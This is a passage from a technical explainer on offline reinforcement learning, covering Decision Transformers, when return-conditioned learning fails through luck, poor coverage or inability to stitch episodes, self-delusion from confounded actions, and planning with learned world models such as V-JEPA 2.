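| Gym, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

An Atari score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional gamer, while 100 in Gym corresponds to an expert policy. The Atari results are mixed and noisy, with only three training runs per game and a standard deviation of 97.5 on Breakout. The Decision Transformer's advantage over CQL in Gym looks clearer than it was, because Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) re-ran CQL on a corrected release of the data, and CQL averaged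 80.6 on the same nine datasets, ahead of the Decision Transformer.

The most striking result is on Key-to-Door. A Decision Transformer trained only on random walks, which succeed 3.1% of the time, succeeded in 94.6% of attempts when conditioned on success. But the return in this task only labels an episode as a success or failure, and behavior cloning on just the successful episodes reached 95.1%, so the Decision Transformer does little more here than condition on success.

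In other tasks, the unsuccessful episodes were useful too. Behavior cloning on the best 10% of the Atari data scored only 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, far below the Decision Transformer, probably because so little data remained. In Gym, where data was plentiful, the same method did about as well as the Decision Transformer.

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return. The achieved return followed it closely in every task, and almost exactly in Pong and two of the walking tasks. In Seaquest, the model could exceed the best return in its data when asked to. For the scores in the table, they requested about five times the best recorded return in both Seaquest and Qbert, but in Qbert the model still did no better than plain cloning. For one of the walking robots, requesting half of the expert's return worked better than requesting all of it, because the data contained lower returns.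 A higher request may therefore not help, since the result depends on how the network generalises, and the user may need to try several requests to find a good one.

### How much the transformer adds

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers, whose only inputs are the current state and the desired outcome. Over the same nine Gym datasets, their scores average 71.7 for this network, 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 74.0 for cloning the best 10% of episodes. Neither the transformer nor the return label seems to have mattered much in these tasks.

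The kind of outcome requested made a bigger difference. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, the small network scored 25.6 when given a desired return and 53.5 when given the goal's coordinates. The Decision Transformer scored 19.8. A return measures only how well some past journey went, so it doesn't give the network a destination. The comparison favours the coordinates, though, because the user has to know what the reward function rewards to supply them.

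The small network also followed requests less smoothly. When trained on data from a mediocre walker and an expert one, it achieved a return of about 70 when asked for 100, and about 105 when asked for 110. It reproduced either the mediocre episodes or the expert ones, with nothing in between. Chen and colleagues had found that returns closely matched requests in walking tasks when the data came from a learning agent's practice, which probably covers intermediate levels of skill. Asking for a particular return works much better if the data contain episodes with similar returns.

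Emmons and colleagues also found that, in a simulated kitchen, networks with nearly the same error on held-out actions differed by as much as a factor of 1.4 in return. An average over all recorded actions may hide large errors on the few actions that decide an episode's outcome. A builder who compares models only by prediction error may therefore choose the wrong one, and has to test them in the environment to find out.

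### Comparisons and changes since 2023

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues later compared methods in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) and found the Decision Transformer preferable when data were poor or rewards rare. With frequent rewards, CQL did better than the Decision Transformer on the D4RL benchmark, which includes the walking tasks, but worse on a set of robot-arm tasks. Five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average Atari score by a factor of 2.5.

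Later experiments with cloning the best episodes undermine the case for using the Decision Transformer when rewards are rare. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) used the nine walking datasets but gave each episode's whole reward at its last step. A small network trained to imitate the best 10% of episodes scored 78.2 on average, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. Its lead over the Decision Transformer is smaller than the variation between training runs, but it used half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. On two robot-arm tasks with a reward only for success, imitating the best episodes succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%. Omori and colleagues explain that in such tasks the return label only marks which episodes are good, and selecting the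 best episodes does the same.

How poorly CQL handles late rewards depends heavily on the set-up. On one dataset for a hopping robot, with all reward given at the end, CQL scored 5.2 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues but 73.9 in those of Omori and colleagues. The low score is therefore poor evidence that value-based methods must fail when rewards come late.

Many later versions bring back the value estimates that the original design avoided. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some that replace the recorded return with a value estimate and others that use value estimates to emphasise better actions during training. Other versions keep the basic idea but change the architecture. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) feeds the requested return into the network from outside the sequence, and *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory that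 the model updates during use.

In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) remove the requested return because very different futures can have the same return, which makes it a poor guide to what should happen next. Their model first learns from recordings without rewards. One part compresses the recent history and predicts a compressed description of the next few steps, and this prediction influences the choice of action. For a new task, the model collects fresh episodes and trains on the better ones. Two critics that estimate *Q* push its actions towards higher reward.

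In tests on four simulated robots, with rewards that were absent from the first stage, the full DT-JEPA system averaged 87.3, against 66.6 for a Decision Transformer given a requested return. DT-JEPA still averaged 80.4 without guidance from the critics, so much of the gain came from other parts of the system. On the usual nine walking datasets, DT-JEPA averaged 87.8, slightly ahead of QT (a transformer trained with *Q*-values) at 86.7. TD3-BC, a value-based method that also imitates the data, averaged 77.7. QT did better in the simplest AntMaze task, scoring 95.0 to DT-JEPA's 77.4. These comparisons come from a new preprint by DT-JEPA's own developers. Because DT-JEPA's second stage collects new episodes, its scores are also weak evidence about what a model can learn from recorded data alone.

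A requested return still has the practical advantage that a user can change it without retraining. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies the Decision Transformer to traffic control, notes that CQL and a related value-based method each produce one fixed policy that cannot be adjusted this way. DT-JEPA also lacks this control. After its first stage, it predicts the future that the recorded policies would probably have produced, whether or not that future is desirable. The goal enters only in the second stage, when the system selects its better episodes and trains against the critics, so DT-JEPA depends on the kind of reward training that upside-down reinforcement learning was supposed to replace.

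## When asking for a high return fails to produce one

Requesting a high return from a Decision Transformer worked in some games and not in others. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem, under three assumptions, about when a user gets the requested return. They use small examples to show what goes wrong without those assumptions.

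### The theorem

The theorem is about an ideal model with unlimited data, which has learned the exact probability of each recorded action given the state and the return-to-go. Episodes last *H* steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1. The assumptions are:

- The requested return occurs in the data. From every starting state, recorded episodes earn exactly that return with probability at least α.
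- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
- The request stays consistent, which means that the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

Under these assumptions,

requested return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)*H*².

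The 1/α term comes from luck in the recordings. If an unusual event with probability ε can produce the requested return, and only a fraction α of episodes earn that return, then up to ε/α of the episodes that the model imitates may have earned it by luck. The 2 comes from luck in the new run, which can change both the rewards and the actions that follow. The factor *H*² arises because a mishap can occur at any of *H* steps, and each can lower the return by at most *H*.

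With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the expected return falls short of the requested return by at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If only one episode in a hundred earns the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than any episode can earn, so it guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, so the bound is zero for any positive α. An ideal model then earns the best possible return when asked for it, provided that some recorded episodes earned it.

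### Luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a single-choice example in which no requested return helps. The numbers below are for ε = 0.1.

| Action | Share of data | Chance of paying 1 | Product | Probability when the user requests 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The bad action accounts for half of the rewards because the recorded agents took it so often, just as patching the symptom accounted for most successful repairs. When asked for the high return, the model therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always picking the good action would earn 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, makes the model pick the good action about 1% of the time.

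Making the environment more predictable doesn't help if the good action becomes rarer in the data at the same rate. Suppose the good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and makes up 1% of the data, while the bad action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.01. Asking for a return of 1 still yields an average return of only 0.5. ε is a tenth of its former value, but α has shrunk by almost the same factor, and the bound depends on their ratio.

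Conditioning at least improved on the data in this example, since cloning would average 0.18. Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate applies here because the return is either 0 or 1. There is no such guarantee when the user asks for one particular return among many. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. If the recorded agents took each action half the time, a clone would average 5.5. A model asked for 100 always takes the risky action, because only that action ever yielded 100, and it averages 1. Asking for 10 would solve the problem, but the user would need to know that 10 is the highest return the agent can reliably get.

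Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this problem on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. A return-conditioned transformer won about 60% of games, and increasing its data from 250,000 to 5 million steps made no difference. The data includes failed gambles, but selecting episodes with high returns excludes them, so gambles appear always to pay off. Paster and colleagues also point out that the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or close to it. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about driving or conversation, where the same action can lead to different outcomes.

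### Coverage

Asking for a high return also works only if the data contains episodes that achieved it, and these can be extremely rare even in a deterministic environment. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent begins by choosing one of two routes. On the better route, the right action earns 1 per step, but the recorded agents take it only a tenth of the time. On the worse route, the right action earns 0.5, and they take it half the time. After a wrong action on either route, the agent earns nothing more.

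Suppose a user requests a return of 3. The better route produces it after three right actions in a row, which have probability 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The worse route needs six, but their probability is 0.5⁶, or one in 64. Most episodes with a return of 3 therefore took the worse route, and so will the model. Raising the request to 4 or 5 increases the worse route's share of the matching episodes. Only a request above *H*/2, the most the worse route can return, rules that route out. But an episode with such a return needs more than *H*/2 unlikely actions in a row, so the data must contain on the order of 10^(*H*/2) episodes before one is likely to appear, or ten billion for 20 steps.

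The theorem assumes unlimited data, so this doesn't contradict it. For finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a separate bound that divides the model's learning error by α, which here is at most 10^(−*H*/2).

Dynamic programming, the calculation behind value-based methods such as CQL, avoids the problem. It builds up values one step at a time, so it needs only examples of single steps. If half the recorded agents choose the better route, one episode in 20 includes at least one right action there. That is enough to learn that the action gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated.

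Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks, using a simulated point that moves around a plane. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right, while the goal was in the centre. In one version, the reward was 1 per step in the goal region and -1 per step in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal region, so few recordings, if any, had a positive return. Neither a Decision Transformer nor the small network of Emmons and colleagues learned to achieve one. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, since the returns then showed which walks had come closer, though IQL, a value-based method, still did better.

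### Stitching

Sometimes the data contain every step of an excellent episode, but the steps are spread across different episodes. Suppose two recorded journeys cross the same bridge, and each half of a journey earns 1 if it is quick and 0 if it is slow.

| Journey | To the bridge | From the bridge | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | main road, 1 | back streets, 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | country lane, 0 | ring road, 1 | 1 |

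The best journey takes the main road and then the ring road, for a return of 2. No recorded journey earned 2, so the data don't determine what the model does when asked for it. If the user requests 1, both recorded journeys match, so the model starts on the main road or the lane with equal probability. After the main road, the program subtracts the reward of 1 and requests 0 for the rest of the journey from the bridge, so the model takes the back streets, as on Monday, and earns 1 in total. After the lane, the request is still 1, so the model takes the ring road and also earns 1.

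All three assumptions hold in this case, and the model earns exactly the return the user requested. The theorem guarantees only that return, which may be far below the best available. Dynamic programming finds the better journey because its calculation doesn't depend on which journey a step came from. The best recorded route onward from the bridge earns 1, so the bridge has a value of 1. The main road then has a value of 1 + 1 = 2, and the lane has a value of 0 + 1 = 1.

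A neural network might still join the halves by generalising to a return it has never seen. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a wall in the plane and recorded two kinds of path. Some went up from the start but never reached the goal, and others reached the goal from the left. The small network did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer, which takes the history of the episode as input, failed completely, as every recorded path that began the same way had missed the goal.

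The small network failed too once the researchers added a third kind of path to the dataset, which went right from the start. It had apparently been taking the most common action until it reached a place where the requested return led it toward the goal, and the new paths changed which action was most common. TD3-BC also struggled on this dataset, perhaps because it partly imitates the data.

### Repairs for luck

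Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal carries no information about chance events. That is, knowing that a recorded episode achieved the goal must not change the probability of any next state, given the history and the actions. A high return usually fails this condition, but the average return across episodes with the same behavior can satisfy it.

Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters using two networks trained against each other. One network uses an episode's cluster label to help predict the next state. The other assigns the labels and is trained to make those predictions worse while keeping the agent's actions easy to predict. The labels therefore come to reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with an estimate of its cluster's average and trains an ordinary return-conditioned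 model. In the two-action example, the clusters would be the two actions, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and a request for 0.9 would always produce the good action.

| Task (best possible score is 1) | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two gambles and a sure payment | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

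These are averages over three training runs, using the best request for each model. For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer at most 0.2, but its table gives 0.8. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds to actions. Its adversarial training is also sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different clusters. ESPER therefore loses much of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive.

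Yang and colleagues add that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and asking for that average then produces a blend of the two. They also found a counterexample to a version of Paster's theorem for policies that see only the current state. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1, and one cluster contains the episodes in which the choices match. A policy that can't remember its first choice will match it with its second only half the time.

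Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned code for the future instead of a return. During training, a penalty removes any information about rewards and next states from the code unless the history and the action already provide it. In use, the program samples many codes, estimates the return each one leads to, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates are correct if the penalty works perfectly and the networks learn without error.

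In versions of the two-action example, Dichotomy of Control earned close to the best possible average at every setting Yang and colleagues tried. They also tested it on a frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer barely improved on cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. But it needs extra networks to propose codes and estimate their returns, and the user no longer requests a return. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stitch.

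*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers a third fix, which keeps the requested return but adds a critic. The critic learns the mean and spread of the returns that followed each action in the data. The transformer then trains on two losses, the usual one for imitating actions and another that grows with the gap between the critic's expected return for the chosen action and the return in the label. Wang and colleagues report gains over plain conditioning in random environments and in tasks that require stitching. The method requires training a second model first, and choosing how optimistic the critic should be and how much weight it gets. Because the critic learns from complete recorded returns, it would value the main road in the journey example at 1, the return of the only recorded journey on that road. Any stitching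 would therefore have to come from generalisation.

### A provable repair for stitching

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the request stays consistent. At every step, their program requests the highest return-to-go any recorded episode achieved from the current state, regardless of what the agent has earned so far. From the bridge, it always requests 1, so the model always takes the ring road. The start is still a problem because both journeys have a return of 1, so the model takes each road half the time and averages 1.5. Liu and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments this policy is never worse than one with consistent requests.

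They close the remaining gap by changing the labels before training. Working backwards through each episode, they replace each step's return-to-go with that step's reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if the sum is higher. Monday's label at the start rises to 1 + 1 = 2, Tuesday's stays at 1, and a request for 2 now produces the best journey. In a deterministic environment, the method provably finds the best policy that the recorded actions allow after *H* − 1 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses only labels from the pass before. The difference seems slight, since dynamic programming is also often carried out in repeated backward passes.

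Their experiments used the version without relabelling, and the gains over the Decision Transformer were small. On the nine walking datasets, the new method raised the average score from 74.7 to about 76.5, while QT, which uses *Q*-values, averaged 89.8. In the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, where stitching matters a great deal, the Decision Transformer scored 0 and the new method scored between 1.4 and 3.4. Adding *Q*-values to the new method raised its score on one of these tasks to about 50. The program must also estimate the best return-to-go from each state, and the right setting depends on how rare good episodes are. In a small maze, a setting of 0.95 worked when 10% of the recorded paths reached the goal, but when only 1% did, the researchers needed 0.99.

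The method also chooses the highest recorded return even when that return came from luck. In the gamble that pays 100 once in a hundred tries, it would request 100 and gamble every time. Liu and colleagues say that such failures in random environments remain an open problem. The table below applies an exact version of each method to the two-action example and the journey example.

| Method | Two actions (best is 0.9) | Two journeys (best is 2) |
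|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.18 | 1 |
| Requesting a return of 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditioning only on what the agent controls | 0.9 | 1 |
| Requesting the best recorded return from each state | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, after relabelling | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.9 | 2 |

Dynamic programming gets both right because it averages over chance events and maximises only over the agent's own actions. However, it is often unstable with neural networks and limited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did better on most of the standard datasets they tried, especially in AntMaze. But the Decision Transformer beat them on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, where the training data was only 25 human demonstrations. The value-based methods improved when trained on 5,000 expert episodes of the same task.

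## Predicting an action and taking it

Suppose the woman in the diary example hears the weather forecast at breakfast but never writes it down. On a sunny morning, she takes an umbrella only if the forecast is for rain later, so a reader who sees "sun, umbrella" in her diary can expect a wet afternoon. If a program instead draws "umbrella" at random and a robot packs one, the entry is no evidence about the afternoon. But a predictor trained on her diary will forecast rain in both cases, because the two entries look the same.

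Observing an action gives evidence about its causes and effects, while setting it from outside (an intervention, which statisticians write as do(*a*)) gives evidence only about its effects. A predictor that generates a sequence receives its own actions back as input, with nothing to mark them as its own. It can therefore treat actions it chose as evidence about their causes, even when the data is unlimited and the predictor is perfect.

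### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each is equally likely to have the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert include the choice and what was in the box, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained on these recordings gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is correct. Suppose it draws box 1 and then predicts what is inside. By Bayes' rule,

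P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize, and would have done the same after drawing box 2. The true probability is still 1/2, because the model chose the box at random. Its inference would be right if the expert had chosen. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The cause is a confounder, a hidden fact that influences both the recorded action and its outcome.

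Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*).

The second leaves out P(*a* | θ), the evidence about θ that an action provides when someone who knows θ chose it. Before the box is opened, the model has no observation either, so each box keeps its probability of 1/2 and the model expects to find the prize half the time.

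The delusion does no harm in a single round, since any guess wins half the time. It matters when the model has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Applying the two formulas to the model's first pull gives these probabilities that the arm it pulled is the best one:

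| | Own pull treated as the expert's | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pull that pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a pull that doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, the model becomes more confident that an arm is the best one after the arm fails. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while an arm is only three times as likely to fail if it is not the best. Every pull, even a failed one, therefore at least doubles the arm's odds against each of the others.

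Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its pulls as the expert's, it settled on the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times, although that arm paid only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early, and in all three runs it chose the best arm for at least four of the last five pulls. Six runs are only an illustration, but their results match what the formulas suggest.

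### What the remedy requires

When the model treats its actions as interventions, it samples a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and updates those beliefs only on the result. This is Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration against reward. Under broad conditions, the model's behaviour converges to the expert's.

But the procedure requires knowledge of what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model's certainty would be justified if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, as when a host puts the prize in whichever box the player picks. The recordings would be the same in both games, so a predictor could not learn from any amount of this data which game it was playing.

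Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching for cases where an expert is available. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples and takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The model's own action stays in the history but is no longer evidence of what the expert knew. They prove that a model trained to the optimum this way treats its past actions as interventions.

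Recordings alone aren't enough for this. If the model picks an action the recorded expert didn't take, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The program can't switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because the hidden fact may be different there. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem and thought a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

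The problem disappears if the model observes everything the expert's choices depended on. If a label on each box shows its contents, the expert's choice adds no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The two predictions also differ little if the observations almost reveal the hidden fact. For example, a camera view of the road may show much of what a driver knows.

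Requesting a high return can cause the same problem. Suppose taxi drivers who listen to traffic reports take the motorway only when it is clear, and the fastest recorded trips all used it. A model that doesn't see the reports will take the motorway when asked for a very fast trip, as if it had heard that the road was clear. For this model, a clear road is another form of luck. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action, so it should not count as evidence about the state of the world.

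### Expecting to play badly

A model can make a related mistake about its own future actions, even if nothing in the world is hidden. It rates an action by what the people in its data would have done next, although the model itself would do something different. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence.

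Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever comes later, and any other sequence loses. The recorded players choose at random. After a first diamond they win only 1/4 of the time, because they need two more diamonds, while after a first heart they win 1/2 of the time. Conditioning on a win therefore gives

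P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

Conditioning on a win reduces the probability of starting with a diamond, the best first card, to below 1/2, because recorded players who started with one usually lost. Yet a conditioned model that did start with a diamond would certainly win, because every recorded player who won from there played two more diamonds.

Part of the shortfall comes from the ordinary weakness of conditioning. Even if the recorded players had always followed a first diamond with two more, conditioning would have picked the diamond with probability only 2/3. Incoherence causes the further drop to 1/3.

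The model can improve by playing the game itself, keeping the games it wins and conditioning again. In the second round of conditioning, the data come from a player who starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time and always wins from there:

P(diamond first | win) = (⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½) = 1/2.

| Rounds of conditioning | Diamond first | Wins after a diamond | Wins after a heart | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
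| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

The first round corrects the later moves. Each round after that doubles the odds of a first diamond, because it now wins twice as often as a first heart.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy under these assumptions:

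- There are finitely many states and actions, and the game starts from a fixed state and ends after a fixed number of steps.
- The policy depends only on the current state, which the agent can see.
- The reward is either given or not, and its probability depends only on the final state and action.
- The starting policy gives every action in every state some probability.

The proof works backwards from the last step. With only one step left, *k* rounds of conditioning give each action a probability proportional to its original probability times its success rate to the power *k*, so the probability of choosing anything but the best actions approaches zero as *k* grows. If several actions are equally good, they keep their original proportions. Once the last step is nearly optimal, the same argument applies to each earlier step in turn. Douglas and colleagues define incoherence as the divergence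 between the policy and its conditioned version, summed over states, and this also goes to zero.

The theorem concerns exact probabilities and doesn't establish how many rounds of conditioning are enough. In a ten-round version of the game, where only ten diamonds in a row always win, the first conditioning would pick a diamond with probability 1/257, and it would take eight more rounds of conditioning to get back to 1/2. Coverage is a problem here too, since a random player produces ten diamonds only once in 1,024 games on average.

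### Training on its own actions

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would fix either failure. In both games, the model's predictions about the people in its data are already exactly correct, and the error comes from applying those predictions to the model itself.

Games that the model plays itself provide the missing information, without an expert. In the game with the boxes, its guesses are independent of where the prize is, so it will find the prize in about half of its games and learn the correct probability of 1/2. But the hidden fact must vary independently of the model's actions, and the results must come from the real game. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on a web full of its own text would only confirm its delusions, since nothing in that text corrects a wrong guess. The two papers are consistent, because it is the real results of the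 model's actions that correct its delusions.

Douglas and colleagues tested the fix for self-delusion on a simulated padlock with 15 switches, where the player can flip one switch each turn. The first ten settings in the code were the same in every game, while the last five changed at random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the fixed part of the code but not the rest. In those games, the lock was always open by the time the expert had finished with the last five switches, so the model predicted that the lock would open after its own flips too.

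The researchers measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock would open and the true probabilities. For scale, a forecaster who is certain of an event whose true probability is 1/4 scores log 4, or 1.386.

| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
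| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Training the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, removed most of its false confidence but hardly improved its success rate. The expert games were still needed, because a model trained only on random play almost never opened the lock. Douglas and colleagues take this as a reason to learn the structure of a task from recordings first and then correct the delusion, which takes far less data.

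To study predictor-policy incoherence, researchers trained a small transformer, in the style of a Decision Transformer, on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They then conditioned it on winning against an opponent who moved at random, recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it further on those and repeated the process. They ran the experiment four times and averaged the scores, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

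| Model asked to win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on its own games | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 |

The model improved even at moving second, although it always moved first in the games used for further training. But its measured incoherence was slightly higher after two rounds than at the start. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. The experiment shows that training the model on its own games improved its play, which would be unsurprising on almost any theory. It provides little evidence that a fall in incoherence was the reason.

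### Evidence from large language models

Language models seem especially prone to self-delusion, because people write with knowledge and intentions that don't appear in the text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". A person who wrote that name would probably have known it was right, so the model's own guess counts as evidence that the name is correct, and the model goes on to generate text defending it. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

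The closest later experiment is by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

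To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. More errors in the history led to more new errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them. But they still got worse as the share of errors rose, so better prediction did not remove the effect, as with the padlock.

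Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, and not to confounding. The two explanations are compatible. The hidden fact could be how careful the writer is. A transcript full of wrong totals probably came from a careless writer, so it is likely to continue with another wrong total. But the experiment can't show whether the model infers carelessness or simply copies a pattern.

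Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the idea that training a model on its own actions fixes the problem. However, these models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and deleting the earlier history helped the other models too. So the training may have taught the models to ignore their past answers rather than corrected what they infer from them.

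The damage also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a model could correctly maintain a counter that increased by one each turn under conditions where it failed to maintain the running total. It also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

A second experiment resembles the five-armed slot machine. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random choices among ten arms, with the last choice repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm's rewards were low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Scale therefore helped here, which counts against the view that better prediction can't cure self-delusion. The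 larger model may have made better use of the instructions and rewards in its input, which show that the earlier choices were not an expert's.

Reinforcement learning on its own choices reduced the small model's habit of choosing the most frequent arm but did not remove it. With at most ten repetitions in the history, the share of choices that went to that arm fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate a standard algorithm for slot machines, and it did about as well as the algorithm. Ortega and colleagues would predict this, because the algorithm uses only the recorded choices and rewards, which were also available to the model.

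There seem to be no direct tests of predictor-policy incoherence in large language models. One possible sign of it is that the 27-billion-parameter model explored too little, trying only 45% of the arms when there were 20. Exploring is worthwhile only if the player later uses what it learns, so a model that predicts mediocre play from itself would undervalue exploring. But there are simpler explanations, such as a general preference for whatever has given the highest rewards so far. Reward training doesn't reliably fix the lack of exploration. The models in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) earned higher rewards after such training, but were also more likely to permanently stop choosing the best arm.

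## Planning with a learned world model

Planning predicts what will follow from an action, whereas conditioning assumes success and infers which action probably came before it. The umbrella program that compared 0.65 for taking the umbrella with 0.1 for leaving it planned one step ahead. Longer plans need a world model that can predict the result of a whole sequence of actions. They also need a search method, because there are usually too many sequences to try them all.

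### The loop

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a simple working example, Meta's robot controller V-JEPA 2-AC. It builds on a network trained on more than a million hours of video to fill in hidden parts of clips. The researchers froze this network and trained a second one on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the camera image will change after a given movement of the arm. The second network predicts features, the numbers the first network converts an image into, rather than the image itself. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for what the operator was trying to do.

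This predictor therefore has no goal of its own. A user supplies one as a photograph of the desired result, and a program then runs a loop:

1. Draw 800 candidate plans at random.
2. Predict the features of the picture that each plan would lead to.
3. Score each plan by the distance between those features and the features of the goal photograph.
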